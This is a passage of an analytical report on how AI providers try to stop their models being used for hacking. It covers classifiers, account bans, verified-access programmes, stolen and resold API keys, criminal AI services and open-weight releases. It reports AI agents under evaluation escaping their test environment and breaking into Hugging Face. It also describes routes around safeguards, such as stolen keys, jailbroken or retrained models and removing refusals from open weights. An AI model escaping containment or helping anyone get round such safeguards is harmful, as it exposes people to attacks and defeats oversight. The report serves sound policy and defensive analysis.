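Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed for this calculation for Claude. In early testing, it recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. That is plausible, because when almost all flags are wrong, a provider can remove most of them without missing more attackers. In the example, 60% fewer flags with the same 95 catches would mean about 6,000 fewer false alarms, though only 2.4% of the remaining flags would be right.

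### Defenders' complaints

Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would block many harmless requests. It set a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard, including those for biology. But that figure covers all users, and the rate could be much higher among security professionals, whose ordinary work looks the most like an attack.

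Users soon complained about the safeguards. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* describes how they could block legitimate security research or send it to the weaker model. The developer paddo (2026) objected in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the safeguards also affect work unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, and paddo attributes the gap to the safeguards' effect on such work. Since the two versions are the same model, the comparison is a fairly good measure of how much the safeguards lower performance.

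Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some harmless requests at first but wanted to make the model widely available as soon as it safely could. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company described its approach as "deliberately more conservative". It made a similar argument about its biology safeguards, saying that the alternative to starting with a very broad classifier was to delay the release while researchers refined the classifier.

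Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. Those on Fable 5.1 interrupt defensive programming much less than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept them broader than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

Blocking a model from doing a task could also hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker refused by one model can try another company's, while a defender may be able to use only the products an employer has approved. This imbalance is most likely for tasks that many models can do. Anthropic accepts this point for finding flaws, and tries to block Fable 5 only from finding those that other widely available models would miss. A block does more good for rarer abilities, because an attacker has fewer alternatives.

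### Account review and bans

Refusals, classifiers and diversion are meant to prevent a model from helping, while account review mostly finds misuse after the model has helped. But account review uses more context, which is an advantage because a hundred requests that each look harmless may together amount to an espionage tool.

Reviewers need records to find such patterns. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models at least as capable, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data, doesn't train models on it, and almost always deletes it after 30 days. Some businesses want a provider to keep nothing. In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative that it says protects data equally well but still lets it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and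 safeguards* (2026). Thirty days is also short compared with many espionage operations, such as SilkParasite, which lasted almost a year.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic found the 832 accounts in their study through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. The most dangerous people stood out for how they organised agents rather than how many techniques they asked for, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect long autonomous runs. It has also used the findings to expand its classifiers and probes.

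An attacker may also use someone else's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an access key stolen from a legitimate customer. An identity check at sign-up would not have helped, because the customer was genuine. A sudden change in the account's activity might have exposed the attacker.

A ban only stops an account from using one company's models. Mali's surveillance platform, for example, kept running with other models after Anthropic's ban. A ban also doesn't remove espionage tools from victims' computers or delete code the model has already written.

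Whether discovery comes too late depends on how long the operation lasts. When the ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, a review the next day could have led to little more than a warning to the victim. Anthropic needed ten days to investigate GTG-1002, but discovery after ten days can still disrupt spies who hope to stay in a network for a year, because once a provider warns the victims, they can change their passwords and look for the intruder.

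Discovering misuse also produces evidence that blocking it can't, because investigators can follow what an account did and sometimes identify its victims. A blocked request doesn't show whether the person who sent it was a spy or a student, or whether another model later answered the same question.

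## Limits on who can use the strongest models

Fable's classifiers treat the same request alike whether it comes from a penetration tester or a spy. Access controls, the rules for who may use a model and with which abilities, are meant to tell the two apart beforehand. People who pass the checks get looser safeguards, while everyone else gets the guarded version or, for some models, no access.

### What a provider can check

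Identity checks usually require a passport or similar document and a live photograph. They tie the account to a real person, whom the police can look for after a break-in, but they don't show that the person is honest. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned rewards for reporting security flaws, which a genuine researcher would also mention in an application. The affiliate might have been approved, but only after giving a real name, which probably deters many criminals.

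An organisation leaves more evidence than an individual does, such as a business registration, security certificates and published research, and it has a reputation to lose. But the provider then depends on the organisation's choice of employees. Intelligence services also hire private contractors, some of which would look respectable based on this evidence.

A user's location is hard to verify. American companies don't offer their strongest models in China, yet Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. ThePrint reports that the exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, and peaked at nearly 3 million a day, an average of over 800 per account.

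Limits based on nationality are even harder to enforce. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that, to comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

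An applicant's purpose is perhaps the hardest thing to check, because the provider relies on the applicant's own description. A provider can ask a testing team to confirm that the owner of each system agrees to the test, but the model can't verify this for a particular network. The provider can, however, limit the abilities it grants. It can give a security team a model that analyses malicious software but still refuses to write exploits, so that approving the wrong applicant does less damage.

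### Project Glasswing

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and lets more people in later. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at breaking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. All of these organisations were to look for and fix flaws in their own programs and in open-source software. Anthropic gave the partners usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

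On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. They included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, became available to the public, but the government's directive ended that access within days. When the government relented, access to Mythos 5 was restored first for a set of American organisations.

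In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their source code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. The scans run through a product called Claude Security, which gives the customer a list of suspected flaws and proposed fixes that a person has to approve.

The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos models to anyone who passes its verification, including individuals. The original Glasswing members moved to the programme's top tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply for a stronger model than about 50 organisations had in April, although it comes with more safeguards. The price has also fallen. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens once the credits ran out, while Anthropic's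 *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current model at $8.

### Two verification programmes

Anthropic calls its scheme the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI started a similar one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with $10 million in credits for defenders, and now calls it Daybreak. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's published terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
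|---|---|---|
| Tier for defensive work | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| Tier for authorised attacks | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access for testing critical systems, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval within Red |
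| Strongest general model in the defensive tier | Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted to the tier | GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same safeguards as for the public |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed, but OpenAI has a separate partner programme |

The companies differ most in what they give an ordinary defender. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its strongest models even in its lowest tier. OpenAI's lowest tier has looser safeguards only on somewhat older or weaker models, and OpenAI reserves looser safeguards on the Astra models for Red.

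OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much a user's access tier matters for advanced attack work. OpenAI wrote requests for things like exploit chains and login bypasses, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time for the public and 2.0% of the time for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, complied 95.0% of the time. For this kind of request, a spy who got hold of a Blue account would have gained almost nothing over public access. Blue is meant to help with other work, such as analysing malware. OpenAI chose difficult requests, and it counted answers rather than working exploits.

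The higher tiers therefore need stricter checks. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts a testing firm that has a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements are sensible, but a state contractor could meet most of them.

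Both companies also want to see what approved users do. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data, and it restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock platform because people can't yet review automated warnings there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was similarly worried in April about platforms where it couldn't see who was asking or why.

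Some defenders get approved quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon. Anthropic aims to review applications within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where demand has slowed reviews. Until they are approved, testers still face the same refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

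### The head start and how long it lasts

Anthropic says Glasswing gives defenders "a head start". The reasoning is that attackers will eventually have models just as good at finding and exploiting flaws, but won't be able to use them against flaws that defenders have already fixed. This works only if defenders find the flaws, the fixes reach users in time, and nobody outside the group gets the model early.

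The first part went well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly eight weeks, or about 200 per organisation. Epoch AI noted that earlier models might have found some of these, but users have safer software either way.

The second part is slower, and Anthropic calls checking, reporting and fixing the flaws the bottleneck. Suppose a partner finds a flaw two weeks into the project and the software's maker takes four weeks to confirm and repair it. If users are as slow to install the fix as the organisations in Verizon's data, where the median was 43 days, half of those who ever install it won't have done so twelve weeks into the project. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published fix to work out where the flaw is, so a head start measured in weeks could leave some slow users worse off for a time.

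Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the general trend. The lead over the best competitor was probably only three to five months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Mythos 5 on AISI's 32-step network by the summer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

*Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Ronen Shetelboim, marketing chief of the security company Cycode, as saying that "restricting one frontier model doesn't restrict the capability for long." He pointed to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that reportedly matched Mythos at detecting flaws by July. But Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's advantage least clear in detection, so a rival could match it there and still lag in writing exploits.

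Defenders keep their head start for a while after a rival developer catches up. GPT-5.6 Sol came with its own safeguards, and attackers need time to adopt a new model. Vapor Panda's agents were mostly using DeepSeek in October, six months after Glasswing began. This suggests that the defenders' lead over attackers lasted longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but one group is weak evidence, and outsiders can't see what an intelligence service runs on its own computers.

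A short head start can also be an argument for giving more defenders access, since those still waiting when it ends gain nothing from it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI offered verified defenders a less restricted model through a programme meant to reach far more of them than Glasswing.

### Who has to wait

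Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by this measure is a reasonable way to protect the most people, but it excludes exiles' newspapers and activist groups, which spies also target. The choice also has commercial effects, because a security company with early access can offer customers something its competitors can't.

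An organisation such as a newspaper can benefit from the strongest models without having access to them. If Apple or the Linux Foundation uses one to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This protects against exploits for common software, but not against fake login pages, and it does little for people whose phones are too old to get updates. Organisations also still have to find the flaws in software they wrote themselves and the mistakes in how they set up their networks.

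Anthropic accepts that too few had access. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest tools. By then about 200 organisations had access, at most one for every thousand that would probably need it. In April it had suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such projects.

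So far the US government has gained influence instead. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access jointly with US officials, and the June directive showed that the government can cut off users abroad in an evening. A power company in Kenya or Peru might reasonably question how much to rely on a tool that another country's officials can withdraw. Poorer applicants also have more trouble meeting the requirements. Certificates, hardware keys and managed devices cost money, and a small hospital without a security team has nobody to fill in the form or use the model.

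### Stolen and resold access

All of these checks concern the person who applies. Afterwards, the provider's computers identify the customer by a session token, which keeps a browser logged in, or an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone with a working token or key looks like the approved customer. Two-factor authentication doesn't help if a thief takes the token after login, because the customer has already supplied both proofs.

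Theft of credentials for AI services is common. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of working session tokens for AI companies and other large technology firms. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against such theft. Customers also publish keys by accident, and sometimes a key becomes dangerous only later. OECD's *Exposed Google API Keys Enable Unauthorized Access to Gemini AI and Data* (2026) reports that older Google keys, which developers had thought safe to put in public code, also gave access to the company's Gemini models.

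Stolen access to a model does more for an attacker than save money. Anthropic points out that the thief can sell the access or use it to run attacks, and that investigators will at first suspect the rightful owner. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month, mixing requests in with the owners' own.

#### The market

Google calls the theft of AI access LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that its Mandiant unit investigated in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that some thieves specialise in gaining access, while others combine the stolen keys into a service and resell it. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one such service sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left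 a single victim with almost $1 million in charges. At that price, it would take some 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the bill. Several victims had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used.

Okta saw sellers advertise discounts of 70% to 90%, and Techzine mentions 40% to 60% in an earlier campaign. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, 龙's Chinese account of a Financial Times interview with Google's John Hultquist, says Google found discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce the price of a $200 subscription to $6. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account, so a ban costs the buyer little.

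Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled this year as demand rose sharply. Better protection could also raise prices by making stolen accounts scarcer, so the increase alone doesn't show that more attackers are buying them. Many buyers may also only want cheap programming help, or live where the AI companies don't sell.

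#### GTG-50021 and GTG-50020

Some resellers also cheat their customers. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic logins, and the group sold these to other resellers. Those resellers could then gain access to legitimate accounts.

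Most stolen accounts give access only to models the public can already use, with the usual safeguards. Access to a restricted model is more valuable, and it was the goal of a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms for money. In 2026 the criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys for several companies' models, then used them to continue the attacks. In a second campaign, the criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and the criminal tried more than a dozen ways to do so.

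Every attempt failed, evidently because none of the stolen keys belonged to someone who could use the unreleased model. A stolen key gives the thief only the access its owner had. This favours small groups, because each organisation that joins is another place to steal access from. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing a working key. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A programme open to thousands of defenders has to assume that somebody will steal access, and it has to limit how long the thief can use it.

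### Keys, budgets and warnings

Anthropic has required organisations in its verification programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. A thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, whereas a ShinyHunters affiliate used an ordinary customer's key for about three weeks. Seven days is still long enough for an attack that takes three hours. From 15 December Anthropic will ban long-lived keys even in the lowest tier and require a form of login that a fake page can't capture. OpenAI already requires individual members to use a physical security key.

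Customers outside these programmes can restrict an API key to certain models, or to their own network addresses so that it doesn't work elsewhere. They can also set a spending limit. KPMG retells the case of a three-person company in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month but was billed more than $82,000 after thieves used its key for 48 hours. A $500 limit would have stopped them in about 18 minutes.

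That would have saved the company, but it wouldn't necessarily have protected anyone the thieves wanted to spy on. A $500 limit would still pay for about three typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs through AISI's hardest network. Spending limits work well against resellers, who need enormous volumes, but poorly against a spy who needs only one successful afternoon. An unexplained rise in use is a better sign of a spy, though Hultquist warns that it is easy to miss in a company that has just introduced AI and expects its bills to grow.

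Companies can also warn one another. The vendor that GTG-50020 robbed held keys from several AI providers, so the first provider to notice the theft could have alerted the others. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities and other companies where appropriate, and it published technical traces of GTG-50021. It doesn't say how quickly warnings go out or how many accounts other companies have closed because of them. Speed matters because one thief in Google's investigation sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

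## Open-weight models and criminal AI services

A provider can cancel a stolen key if it notices the theft, but it cannot cancel access to an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, because the model's parameters, or weights, are files on that person's own machine.

### Where a developer's control ends

Monitoring, classifiers and bans work only if requests pass through the provider's computers. When a model runs on a private server, its developer doesn't see the requests, can't check users' identities and has no accounts to ban.

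Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can change how the model refuses requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that later finds a weakness can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. Websites that host models can take copies down, which hinders many casual users, but an intelligence service would presumably have kept its own copy.

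An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, thought GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but said that people who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

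Hardware is a more practical limit. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that most people can run only small models at home, which are usually weaker than the leading closed ones. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. But people can rent computers or pay a hosting company. AISI estimated that a long run on its 32-step network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. A hosting company can monitor its customers, but the model's developer can't require every host to do so.

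### The gap in months and in scores

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks, but on the 32-step network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it has few such networks.

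The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open-weight models have become more capable.

The table combines scores reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) with those from a joint test in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

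| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step network, July | Kimi K3: 17 steps on average | Strongest US models: 28.5 steps |
| Exploits that give full control, July | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Strongest models: 20 of 41 on average |
| New small company network, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Harder version of that network, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 success | Mythos 5: none |
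| Zero Energy, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | Mythos 5: none; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the December test had too few attempts to show whether the two models differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, a little further behind. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to lag more in hacking than they do overall.

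The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 19 open-weight models with seven closed ones on a benchmark of security work and found that the best of each did equally well when given enough time to finish. GPT-6 Astra is ahead on Irregular's long, multi-stage attacks, succeeding 59% of the time. The company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had begun to solve them, which no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025.

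Open-weight models may be about as far behind closed models in ability as before, even though the gap in months has shrunk. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could handle doubled every eight months. At that pace, a gap of six to ten months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, a gap of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The shorter gap still gives defenders less time to prepare, because open-weight models reach any given level sooner after closed models do.

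### How long access limits help

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the gap between closed and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model will match it between about March and June 2027. Martin cites a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight models had already made restrictions on Mythos pointless. That was premature, because GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, averaged 11 steps on the 32-step network, far below the leading closed models. The argument is stronger now for Mythos 5 but still wrong for the Astra models. Access limits seem to give defenders about half a year with each new generation, which helps companies that install fixes within weeks but does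 little for those that take a year.

For an attacker without special access, however, the practical gap is smaller than the measured one. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with only 1.5% of advanced attack requests from the public, so a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a spy.

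*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the time between two releases also differs from the time attackers take to switch models. Vapor Panda was still mostly using DeepSeek in October, although DeepSeek V4-Pro had been weaker than GLM-5.2 on AISI's ranges in July. The group may have been slow to switch, or it may not have needed a better model to attack 200 organisations.

### Kimsuky's offline models

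Kimsuky, an espionage group in North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, was running language models on its own server by the summer of 2026. The South Korean security company Genians published the evidence on 9 August. According to *The Offline Turn* by cyberwarrior76, the operators had installed and run three programs for using language models locally. They had also connected a search tool to documents they held, and Genians recovered a query for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

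Other parts of the setup were less advanced. The operators had gathered software for building AI agents, and speech recognition models that could transcribe stolen recordings, but their presence on a server doesn't show that anyone used them against a victim. The newsletter describes the evidence as credible but uncorroborated.

Kimsuky assembled its AI tools around models that other people had published, which takes much less skill and money than making a model. The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack* (2026) reports that Genians found no evidence that the group had made its own model, though the headline of The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* could give that impression.

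Local tools let Kimsuky process documents offline without sending anything sensitive to an AI company, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. A spy who uploads a stolen diplomatic cable to a commercial chatbot risks losing the account and revealing the theft. When the work is done offline, the theft can be exposed only through the server, as happened in this case.

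The group was experienced long before this, so the case provides little evidence about beginners. AI probably helped it mostly by saving labour. Even a mediocre model can quickly sort through stolen documents and recordings that people would otherwise have to read or listen to. This work doesn't require the hacking ability that AISI measures, so the gap between open-weight and closed models does little to prevent it.

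### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Criminals also offer each other AI services under their own brand names. In November 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two of these services. WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month and KawaiiGPT is free, according to *Hacking as a Prompt*. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* reports that both had hundreds of subscribers on the messaging service Telegram. Some of these subscribers were presumably researchers or curious people rather than criminals.

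The advertising promises functional ransomware within 30 seconds. The speed means little, because any chatbot can write a short program in that time, and the scripts Unit 42 obtained in its tests were fairly basic. One could log in to neighbouring computers as a legitimate user, but Red Hot Cyber notes that it offered nothing fundamentally new. Another found saved emails on a Windows computer and sent them out. That is a real espionage function, but a spy would still have to get the script onto the victim's computer and keep it from being noticed.

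Expert Insights' *Malicious LLMs Put Advanced Cyber Tools in the Hands of Inexperienced Hackers* (2025) goes further, saying that these services let low-skilled attackers do what used to take high skill. The tests don't support that, since they didn't involve a group of beginners or a victim's network. Unit 42 itself concluded that the services make basic code and deceptive emails easier to produce, which seems about right for 2025.

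Unit 42 calls both services purpose-built models, but their names don't show which underlying models they use. The first WormGPT, from 2023, used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. WormGPT 4 appears to be either a heavily retrained model or one kept jailbroken, according to CyberInsider's *Malicious AI tools can generate ransomware payloads on the fly*. If the service passes requests to a commercial model, that model's provider can detect the traffic and cut it off. If it runs a retrained copy of an open-weight model, only the seller or the police can shut it down.

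Selling criminal AI services looks less attractive than it did. Thieves have resold unlimited access to advanced commercial models for about $60 a month, only $10 more than WormGPT 4 costs, although those models still have their safeguards. And GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. A service like WormGPT 4 can still sell convenience, mainly to people who can't set up a model themselves and who are also the buyers least able to judge the product's quality.

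### Arguments over open release

The most concrete case for open release comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that commercial models refused to analyse evidence from the live attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A defender under attack can't wait two days for Anthropic to review an application. But Hugging Face might not have needed an open-weight model if it had already held verified access to a less restricted one, so the incident also supports approving defenders before an emergency.

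Verification doesn't make customers less dependent on the provider, though. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers abroad lost both models overnight. A downloaded model would have kept working. AISI adds that users of open-weight models can adapt them to their own tasks, keep their data private and rely on the models not to change, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

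Open models cost defenders more than they appear to. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that they replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking results. Suppose a closed model charges $100 to scan a program and reports ten real flaws and five false alarms, while an open one costs $10 and reports the same ten flaws with 50 false alarms. If checking each report takes $80 of an engineer's time, the closed model costs $1,300 and the open one $4,810. False alarms are less of a problem for an attacker, who may need only one real flaw.

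The main argument for withholding a model's weights is that a developer can't recall them once they are published, but can still publish them later if withholding them proves to be a mistake. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models have less protection and therefore favour attackers.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells closed models, so he has an interest in making that warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, partly because of Kimi K3's weak results in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in December have made that reassurance out of date.

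Withholding a model prevents less harm when attackers can download a similar one. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro to itself, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.3, so the harm from releasing K3.1 Pro is only the difference between the two. This reasoning is correct for each release, but people can use it to justify all of them. If each new model is 5% better than the last, no single release adds much, but after fifteen releases the newest model is about twice as good as the original.

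### Measures for downloadable models

#### Testing before release

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer tested the model on 50 challenges from Irregular and judged its hacking ability competent but limited. Beam was rated "Limited" partly because it added no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models. That baseline allows the gradual rise described above, whereas a fixed limit, such as completing a particular cyber range, would stay the same as those models improved.

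A test also covers only the version the developer is about to publish. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports that further training raised an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, from 29.6% to 58.1% on a benchmark of software flaws, ahead of larger general models such as GLM-5.2. A model that looks harmless at release may therefore become much more capable after someone else trains it further. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes such evaluations as better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

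Testing a model before release has little effect on legitimate users, who usually wait only a short time. But the wait has to be long enough for somebody to act on the results. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release its weights.

#### Filtering training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning to hack. Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later training stage. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The model then solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit-writing test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering.

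The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but Maier is right that an 81% success rate is still high for a model that anyone can download. The model also matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. It had the same base as Kimi K3, so it may have kept what it learned earlier in training. Someone with the weights could also train it on security material again. The 28.5-percentage-point gain in *CyberFactory* is three times the loss from Moonshot's filtering, but the two tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

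Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Filtering may achieve that modest aim, but it also hinders defenders, because a company that wants to check whether a flaw in its own software is dangerous needs the same ability that Moonshot reduced.

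#### Safeguards that resist removal

Some researchers hope to build refusals that would survive changes to a model's weights, or at least take substantial resources to remove. There is no evidence yet from the leading open-weight models that this works for hacking. In its original form, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted requests meant to trick it to some degree, but this kind of resistance doesn't prevent someone from removing refusals by changing the weights.

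AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety but that combining several could reduce the risk. Removing a tamper-resistant safeguard would need to be harder for an attacker than switching to an unprotected model, which currently takes almost no effort. Such a safeguard could also hinder legitimate users, many of whom choose open-weight models because they can modify them.

#### Delayed release

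Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company had trained the model to find flaws, but its page for *GLM-5.3* says the model's security abilities grew faster than expected. An analyst quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* thought it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

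Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The two-week delay is probably too short to fix most of them, let alone for users to install the fixes. It adds about a tenth to the time defenders get from a gap of four to seven months. Moonshot's delay for K3.1 Pro was shorter, at about 11 days.

A three-month delay would allow more time to install fixes, but defenders would also have to wait for the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so with such a delay Hugging Face would have had to investigate the July break-in with an older model.

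## Laws on AI developers and on intrusion tools

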